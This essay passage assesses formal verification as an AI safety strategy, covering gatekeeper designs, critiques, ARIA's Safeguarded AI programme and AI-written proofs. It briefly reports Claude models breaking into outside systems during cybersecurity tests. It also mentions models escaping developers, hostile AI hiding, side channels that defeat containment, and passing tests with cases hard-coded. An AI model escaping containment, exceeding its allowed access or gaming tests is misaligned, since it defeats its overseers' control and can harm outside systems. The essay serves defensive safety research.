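But the four numbers affect one another. If AI makes proofs cheap, companies and universities may produce them without help from altruists. Regulation could have the same effect by giving companies a reason to pay for proofs.

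| Belief | Specification | Tools in time | Adoption | Not done anyway | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.009 |
| AI makes proofs cheap | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.036 |
| AI makes proofs cheap, so others do the work | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.0072 |
| The law requires proofs | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.027 |
| The law requires proofs, so companies do the work | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.0054 |
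| The requirement is narrow and easy to write | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.027 |

A researcher can become much more optimistic that verification will succeed and still see less reason to work on it, because when others take over the work, one more person's effort adds less than it did before.

The calculation also leaves out how much harm meeting each requirement would prevent. A narrow requirement is easier to specify, but meeting it usually prevents less harm. If it prevented only a third as much as the original, that loss would exactly cancel the benefit of the higher chance of success.

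Whether a result of 1% is low also depends on what else the person could do. The same test can count against human feedback. Companies were likely to adopt it because it made their products more useful, but for the same reason they would probably have developed much of it anyway. Anyone who left verification to computer scientists because they were already working on it could have left feedback to companies for a similar reason, at least once its commercial value was clear.

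This flexibility is a weakness of reasoning about leverage. In a later part of *What just happened?*, Ngo, who used to work at OpenAI, argues that people can easily convince themselves that almost any research makes a difference, because they can choose among many possible futures. He thinks such reasoning helped alignment researchers justify work that mainly made AI more capable. In the table, changing one or two guesses moves the result from about 0.5% to 3.6%, which is enough for anyone, including advocates of verification, to reach the conclusion they already preferred.

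### Whether others did the work

MIRI's argument from neglect was sound only if the existing verification community was working on what alignment would need. That community did a lot of work on ordinary software, from the seL4 kernel to Amazon's cloud systems. Academic researchers also greatly improved the tools for verifying trained networks, though most of these researchers studied local robustness.

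Christiano thought the relevant question was what to prove, but the community paid much less attention to it. Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Jacob Steinhardt, August 19, 2015* (2015) shows that people in the field already knew this. Muehlhauser, who had moved to Open Philanthropy, asked Steinhardt whether there was any security research that might matter for advanced AI and take decades, but was getting little investment because it was not yet urgent.

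Steinhardt, then a graduate student at Stanford, answered that computer scientists could verify only specific, low-level contracts, for example that a program never reads data without permission or that a number stays within a certain range. They did not have the mathematics to state complicated requirements about the real world, and he thought too few people were working on this. He also said the most talented researchers tended to choose machine learning over computer security.

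In the late 1990s, Holtman decided against an academic career in formal methods, partly because he thought the field had too little interest in moving beyond toy problems, and partly because industry and regulators weren't asking for more. If he was right, the field could be large and active without working towards what advanced AI would require.

MIRI's argument was reasonable for proof tools and general software, but weak for specifications. Steinhardt thought better tools might make researchers more interested in complex requirements, and that others would probably follow up if someone developed a new approach. If so, a small group might have achieved a lot by taking the first steps and leaving much of the later work to the existing community.

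Open Philanthropy suggested in its notes that Alex Aiken, who had just received a grant from the Future of Life Institute, might be interested in verifying more complex systems. But Aiken's project was to prove that certain programs obey the laws of probability, which mathematicians had written down long before.

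## The case that verification was a neglected bet

Alignment researchers left verification to others partly because they doubted it would succeed in time. Its advocates reply that an approach with a small chance of success is worth pursuing when the possible benefit is large and hardly anyone is working on it. They also expected AI to eventually do much of the work, and by 2026 AI was writing proofs faster than any group of people could.

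### Reasons to start early

Tests can easily miss a rare mistake in a program, but an attacker who reads the code may find it in an afternoon. Steve Omohundro, a computer scientist, bases his case for provably safe AI on the threat of such attackers. He thinks complex systems are very unlikely to be safe by accident, and that powerful AI systems will find and exploit whatever flaws exist. In his view, no defence will hold without proof, though proof doesn't make security easy. This argument is persuasive for software, where people can say what counts as a break-in, but it doesn't help with requirements that nobody can write down.

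Proofs also take years to prepare. The seL4 team needed about 20 person-years, and more money can't always speed up the work, because engineers discover the gaps in a specification by using it. Anyone who expected to need proofs by 2030 had reason to start before the need looked urgent.

Advocates could also hope that machines would take over the work of writing proofs. A small program can check a proof, so people can accept a proof from an AI system they don't trust. In 2024, Omohundro reported that several experts expected AI to prove theorems at the level of a human PhD by 2026, a forecast that was, if anything, too cautious.

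### A varied portfolio

Victoria Krakovna, a safety researcher at DeepMind and a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, made a more general argument for unpopular research in *Portfolio Approach to AI Safety Research* (August 2017). She pointed out that nobody knew what advanced AI would look like, so she wanted different teams to work from different assumptions. She thought a line of research was worthwhile if it helped cover the range of reasonable assumptions. For example, MIRI's work was controversial, but it relied on a combination of assumptions that no other group was exploring.

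Some invented numbers show when this argument works. Suppose a field's main approach has a 60% chance of success. Ten more researchers could raise that to 61%, or they could start a second approach with only a 5% chance. The field's overall chance then depends on when the second approach works:

- only in cases where the first works too: 60%
- independently of the first: 62%
- only in cases where the first fails: 65%

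The second approach can therefore be the better choice even though it will probably fail, provided it doesn't fail for the same reasons as the first.

A proof covers behaviour that experiments can miss because it is rare or because a model hides it during tests. But neither method helps with a kind of harm that people can't recognise, because they can't label examples of it or write a specification that forbids it.

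The neglected options Krakovna named included AI built from separate modules and more direct ways of defining safety concepts. Both would make proofs easier, but she did not name formal verification itself. She suggested explicitly specifying obvious, stable preferences, such as the preference for breathable air, and using more abstract methods for vague ideas such as fairness. Where the two approaches overlapped, each could be used to find mistakes in the other.

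Her argument is a reason to spend something on verification, but it doesn't establish how much. People can argue that almost any unusual approach diversifies a portfolio. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, one of the sharpest critics of provable safety, also favours a portfolio that includes formal verification. The disagreement is about how large verification's share should be and what anyone should promise it can do.

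### The proposals of 2023 and 2024

Max Tegmark and Omohundro revived the promise in "Provably safe systems" (2023). They wanted proofs that nobody can log into a computer without the right credentials, that a DNA synthesiser can't make certain pathogens, and that an AI chip works only in approved places or for a limited time.

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, set out a more general design. Their 17 authors include Stuart Russell and Tegmark, who had written the 2015 agenda with Daniel Dewey, and Sanjit Seshia, who had worked on verified AI since 2016. The design has three parts:

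- a world model, which describes what could happen after each thing the AI might do
- a safety specification, which states what must not happen, or how unlikely it must be
- a verifier, which checks the AI's output against the specification, using the world model

A "gatekeeper" checks the AI's outputs and lets only those that pass reach the world. The AI can be a network that nobody understands, because the proof is about its output. Kumar and Fallenstein had used the same division in their 2017 toy agent, in which a simple verifier checked proposals from an untrusted "suggester".

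### Whether a proof can cover the physical world

*Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (Dickson, 2024) objects that people can prove things about symbols but not about the world. Engineers used a formal tool to check the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars, but they proved nothing about the landing or about whether a transistor would fail on the way down. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and by one analysis software accounts for roughly 20% of the risk. On those figures, perfect software would reduce the failure rate only from 50% to about 40%.

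Andrew Dickson argues that a proof that a drone can't crash would be worth a lot of money, so some such proofs would already exist if they were remotely practical. Omohundro accepts that the limited use of formal methods is evidence that they are difficult, but thinks AI is rapidly changing both the need for them and the tools.

Nora Ammann, a co-author of the 2024 proposal, published the fullest answer, *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*. She agrees that every guarantee is about a model. But the model need not be exact, as long as it allows for everything the real system might do. Formal-methods researchers call such a model a sound overapproximation.

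Suppose an AI controls the cooling of a server room. The room is at 40 degrees, and the equipment fails above 50. An exact model might predict that the room warms by 0.5 degrees a minute with the fans off, but such an exact figure will nearly always be slightly wrong. A cautious model gives only an upper limit, such as 0.8 degrees a minute. If that limit is correct, the room can't pass 48 degrees in ten minutes, so the AI can safely switch the fans off for that long.

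If engineers know less about how fast the room heats and have to allow for 2 degrees a minute, the room might reach 60 degrees in ten minutes, and the proof fails. They can still guarantee safety for five minutes. Ammann describes a design that uses such short guarantees by pairing an advanced controller with a simple backup. The verifier only has to prove that, over the next couple of steps, the backup could still rescue the system, in this case by turning on the fans. It doesn't have to prove that the advanced controller is always safe.

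Switching to a safer backup controller works when the backup can undo the damage. If an AI has published instructions for a weapon, switching won't get them back.

Ammann also sees options between certainty and mere estimates. A verifier might prove that two machines never run at the same time, or that the chance of overheating is at most 1%. A weaker kind of proof shows only that an estimate would become correct with enough computation. Dickson had said that the proposal's supporters believed in failure rates of exactly zero, which is a stronger position than Ammann's.

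Her example of a good abstraction is less convincing. Google DeepMind trained a table-tennis robot in a simulation that represented the soft rubber of the bat with three extra springs, and this was accurate enough for the robot to beat most people. The robot shows that a crude model can be useful, but a guarantee requires a proven limit on the simulation's error, which she acknowledges nobody had established.

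She adds a monitor that watches the running system and switches to the backup if the world stops matching the model. A critic in the comments on her reply called the hope for useful cautious models "risible", and said that monitoring would be pointless if the guarantee were real. The objection to monitoring is mistaken because, in the terms of the 2015 agenda, the guarantee holds only while the environment assumption φ is true, and the monitor checks φ. The objection to cautious models is harder to answer, because engineers can find reliable limits for a server room but nobody has found them for how a paragraph affects its readers.

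### Dangerous DNA

The two sides argued most about DNA synthesisers. According to Dickson, proving that a new virus is harmless would require simulating the virus and a human body over several years. In 2022, researchers simulated 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells. The simulation would also need data about its starting point. A 2024 map of a millionth of a human brain took up 1.4 petabytes, so a map of the whole brain would take up about 1.4 million petabytes.

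Omohundro answered that he and Tegmark had never proposed anything like this. In their proposal, a biosafety board would list the safe sequences, and the machine would come with a proof that it makes only those. Checking a sequence against a list is simple, which leaves the physical problem of building a tamper-proof machine.

That is a much more realistic proposal, but its proof covers less. The board decides which sequences are safe, and it can make mistakes. Laboratories would also have to wait for approval before making anything new, which is often the purpose of their work.

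Harm to other systems is hard to specify even when no biology is involved. A commenter who strongly supports verified code gave the example of a program that sends a series of ordinary requests to someone else's database and triggers an unknown bug there. A programmer can prove that the program meets its specification, but proving that it never harms another system would require a formal description of every system it might contact, including the bugs nobody has found.

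Dickson also raised the problem that someone using a chatbot over the internet can't tell whether the company is running the system it verified. Ammann's *Safeguarded AI* (2026) lists this among the open problems.

### Weights, world models and tools

Hatfield-Dodds (2024), in *Formal Verification is Overrated*, approaches the subject as a developer of software tools. He maintained Hypothesis, which about a million developers use to test software on automatically generated inputs. He thinks even a small language model, with a few billion parameters, is far beyond what verifiers can usefully handle. Treating the model's rounded arithmetic as exact would make verification easier, but the conclusions would no longer apply to the real model.

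Omohundro agrees that verifying the inside of a transformer is impractical, and says this is why the proposals put a gatekeeper around it. Hatfield-Dodds replies, in effect, that this only moves the problem to the world model, which someone now has to show matches the world. He would rather people list the dangers directly and explain why each would or wouldn't occur.

Ammann responds that every safety method depends on assumptions about the world, and that the assumptions in a world model are at least written down where others can examine them. This is an advantage, because someone who reads that a room never warms by more than 0.8 degrees a minute can measure whether that is true. But the advantage shrinks as the model grows, since few people will check a model with a million such statements.

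They also disagree about "tool AI", which answers questions and solves problems without pursuing goals of its own. Omohundro thinks people could give such a system a formal statement of any problem they want solved and get back a solution with a proof. Hatfield-Dodds expects explicit software to perform worse than machine learning at the things machine learning does best. He also thinks people would quickly turn the tool into an agent by repeatedly asking it what a robot should do next.

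A gatekeeper could block some of those actions, but only where someone has installed one. Omohundro acknowledges that a hostile AI would try to hide, and that his long-term designs require all AI systems to run on a single proven infrastructure. Those designs would therefore need a worldwide political agreement as well as mathematics to succeed.

### The UK's Safeguarded AI programme

The largest test of these ideas is Safeguarded AI, the £59 million programme of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). David Dalrymple, the first author of the 2024 proposal, designed it to show that advanced AI could do valuable work under mathematical guarantees. He hoped this would build a consensus that powerful AI should act only through gatekeepers.

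The programme changed course in November 2025. In the ARIA interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains why the programme cancelled a competition for a team to develop specialised AI for writing models and proofs. General-purpose models had improved faster than he expected, and he thought they would soon have many of the necessary abilities anyway. By then he thought it more likely than not that no applicant would win.

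Ammann has since taken over from him. In May 2026 she wrote that the programme had moved the £18 million set aside for this work, nearly a third of its budget, into tools that let AI agents build formal models and proofs. She also wrote that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely, so the programme now aims to make society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity. It will finish at the end of 2027.

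Dalrymple's leading idea for a demonstration was a verified firewall to protect the internet connections of power grids, water systems and air traffic control. The precedent is HACMS, the DARPA programme that secured a quadcopter and a helicopter. Kathleen Fisher, who led HACMS, now runs ARIA.

Ammann still hopes to move on to machines, energy networks and scientific models. But the best-funded attempt to design provably safe AI now begins with proofs about ordinary software. Engineers already knew how to write such proofs in 2009, but the cost of writing them has changed since then.

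### Proofs written by machines

"Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2" (Anthropic, November 2026) reports that dozens of AI agents under one researcher wrote the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days. Anthropic had published the proof in September. "Formalizing the Enormous Theorem" (Axiom Math, October 2026) reports that dozens of agents directed by the company's staff produced a computer-checked version of the classification of finite simple groups in 24 days. The human proof runs to about 15,000 pages, and formalizing it exposed errors in the published arguments, most of them minor.

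Mathematicians had already proved both theorems. The agents had to turn arguments written for people into proofs a machine can check, work that is also slow in software verification. But Fermat's Last Theorem can be stated in one line: no positive whole numbers satisfy xⁿ + yⁿ = zⁿ when n is greater than 2. Few programs have a specification that short, or one that everybody agrees on.

*Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (Smith, 2026) provides the best comparison for software. Anthropic and the formal-methods company Theorem used Claude to prove security properties of 123 open-source libraries, collections of code that other programs rely on. The proofs are about the compiled code that the processor runs, so they don't depend on the compiler translating the programmers' code correctly.

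The seL4 team wrote about 200,000 lines of proof in 20 person-years, or 10,000 lines per person-year. At that rate, the libraries' 180 million lines would have taken 18,000 person-years. This comparison exaggerates the gain, because machines may write longer proofs than people would, and proving a security property usually takes less work than proving, as the seL4 team did, that a kernel does exactly what its specification describes. But even if the estimate is 100 times too high, the libraries represent 180 person-years of work, more than the alignment field of 2017 could have spared.

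### Which obstacles cheap proof removes

Galois' *Specifications Don't Exist*, by Mike Dodds, opens by distinguishing things that are difficult from things that are merely expensive. Machine-written proofs address the expense. That matters more for some of the four explanations for the field's turn away from verification than for others.

They do little about the missing specification of human intent. AI can draft specifications and compare them with a description in English, but someone still has to know what people want. Ammann expects trust to concentrate in the specifications and assumptions, because people will have to audit them. Nobody will read 180 million lines of proof, so people will have to read the statements those lines prove. If one of those statements specifies the wrong thing, AI will now produce a flawless proof of it much sooner.

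The size of trained networks also remains a problem. Each undecided unit can double the number of cases to check. In the worst case, a prover that works 1,000 times faster can therefore handle only about ten more such units, since 2¹⁰ is roughly 1,000. AI would help more by first advancing interpretability, because an explanation of how a network works would allow a shorter proof.

Researchers liked experiments because they gave quick results that companies could use. Machine-written proofs about software now do the same, which somewhat weakens the reason for preferring experiments. In the interview on the 2025 change of course, Dalrymple pointed out that AI companies could also train their models on proof tasks. A model can pass a set of tests with a program that handles only the tested cases, but a proof has to cover every case. Developers still need experiments to find out what a model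 does when nobody has specified what it should do.

Judgments about leverage change most. Verification is now far more likely to succeed, which makes funding it more worthwhile, but companies also have their own reasons to pay for it, so other funders may add less. ARIA's organisers, for example, cancelled a competition and stopped funding the development of AI that writes proofs because they had become more optimistic about it.

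Making proofs easy to produce thus almost eliminates one obstacle, the labour of proving things about ordinary software. But that labour was never the main reason to doubt proofs about trained networks or human values.

### Trained networks

Few people now defend proof as a way to make large trained networks safe. Quinn Dougherty has given up on it, and Hatfield-Dodds and Omohundro, who disagree about most of the subject, both consider it impractical.

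Small networks that control machines are the main exception. Ammann hopes to use "neural certificates", in which a second network learns a function that makes the first one easier to verify. Suppose a controller halves a drone's tilt x every second. The function V = x² then falls to a quarter of its value every second, so the drone must level out. A verifier only has to confirm that V falls from every possible state, and doesn't have to trace whole flights. Such a function is hard to write by hand for a real drone, but a network can often learn one. The verifier checks the function directly, so the learning process doesn't have to be reliable.

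### The software around AI systems

Dougherty now backs hardening the software that AI containment and critical infrastructure depend on. Researchers who work on containing untrusted AI rely on programs such as SSH, which administrators use to control computers remotely, and one of these researchers asked Dougherty to make sure SSH isn't broken. Fewer flaws in power grids and other critical systems would also make it harder for a model that escapes from its developers to do damage. Dougherty argues that the prospect of superintelligent attackers could justify far more hardening than ordinary crime does.

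In *Can we secure AI with formal methods* (2025), Dougherty turned a newsletter on guaranteed safe AI more explicitly towards AI security. Dougherty claims much less for verification than the name "guaranteed safe" implied, describing it as one slice of Swiss cheese, a layer with holes that other layers have to cover. The holes include mistakes in the specification and "side channels", such as the time a computation takes or the power it draws, which attackers can use to learn secrets.

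RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* applies the same approach to the buildings where AI models run. The design is meant to protect models from the most advanced state attackers. It divides the system into zones, uses devices that let data flow in only one direction, and relies on formally verified rules for communication between zones.

The cybersecurity tests in which Claude models broke into outside systems show what verification could prevent. Someone had connected the test machines to the internet by mistake. The requirement that no message from these machines reach an outside address is short and formal, and it doesn't refer to human values. A verified barrier could have enforced it, whatever the model was trying to do. But a proof would not have helped if the same person had given the barrier the wrong list of addresses or run the tests outside it.

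### AI designed to be provable

The ambitious version of AI designed to be provable needs a world model that covers whatever the AI might affect. Nobody has built one for a general assistant, and ARIA no longer counts on international agreement that provable AI should be compulsory.

A narrower version looks much more promising. Dougherty describes an AI that can affect the world only by submitting pieces of code, each with a proof that it meets a specification written by human overseers. The method works best for code that only calculates a result, because the specification doesn't have to describe the outside world. Dougherty doubts that the method would contain a superintelligent system forever, since side channels remain, but expects AI to become very good at writing proofs before it becomes that dangerous. The method would be useful during that period.

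### Judging the choice by foresight and by outcome

Whether researchers chose well in 2017 is a separate question from how their choice turned out, because declining a bet at poor odds is sensible even if the bet would have won.

Given what people knew in 2017, alignment researchers were reasonable to stay away from proofs about trained networks. Verifiers could handle networks of a few hundred units, nobody could specify what an advanced assistant should do, and experiments were starting to produce results. It was also reasonable to leave proof tools and the verification of general software to the existing formal verification community, which was large and had already verified an operating system kernel.

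The field had less reason to neglect the parts of the problem that nobody else was working on. In 2015, Jacob Steinhardt said that too few people studied how to state complicated requirements about the real world. Kumar and Fallenstein needed about four more person-years for their toy agent. At an assumed $150,000 per person-year, that is $600,000, or about 6% of what AI Impacts expected the field to spend in 2017. This was a lot for a toy agent, but a field that wanted a varied research portfolio could have afforded it over several years. The agent's design also resembles what Dougherty and the supporters of gatekeepers now propose.

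Results so far support the decision to turn away from verifying trained networks. Verifiers improved greatly without the alignment field's help and still can't prove a large model safe. A few more researchers probably wouldn't have changed this.

If the field had spent a tenth of its 2017 budget on software verification every year until 2025, it could have paid about seven people, for some 60 person-years of work in all. At the seL4 team's pace, they would have written around 600,000 lines of proof. Claude wrote 300 times as many for the 123 libraries. Most of the handwritten proofs would now seem a poor use of the money, because such proofs have since become cheap to produce.

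Sixty person-years could have produced other work of lasting value. A team might have worked out what a secure test environment has to guarantee, written specifications for the software that protects a model's files, and tried them on real systems to find the gaps. It might also have trained people to judge whether a specification says what its users mean. As proofs take less effort to produce, these become the scarce part of the work.

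It is uncertain how much harm the delay caused. A good specification for test environments might have prevented some of the 2026 incidents, but only if companies had adopted it, and Dougherty's main worry in 2021 was that they wouldn't. Nobody has shown that the lack of verification led to a disaster that earlier work would have averted. The full harm may also depend on attacks that haven't happened yet.

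Alignment researchers also lost little by waiting for AI provers, because other people were building what the provers needed. Many of the provers were trained on Mathlib, a large library of mathematics that volunteers had written for the proof assistant Lean, and they relied on checkers that formal-methods researchers had spent decades developing. There was no comparable library of specifications for AI test environments, access controls or gatekeepers.
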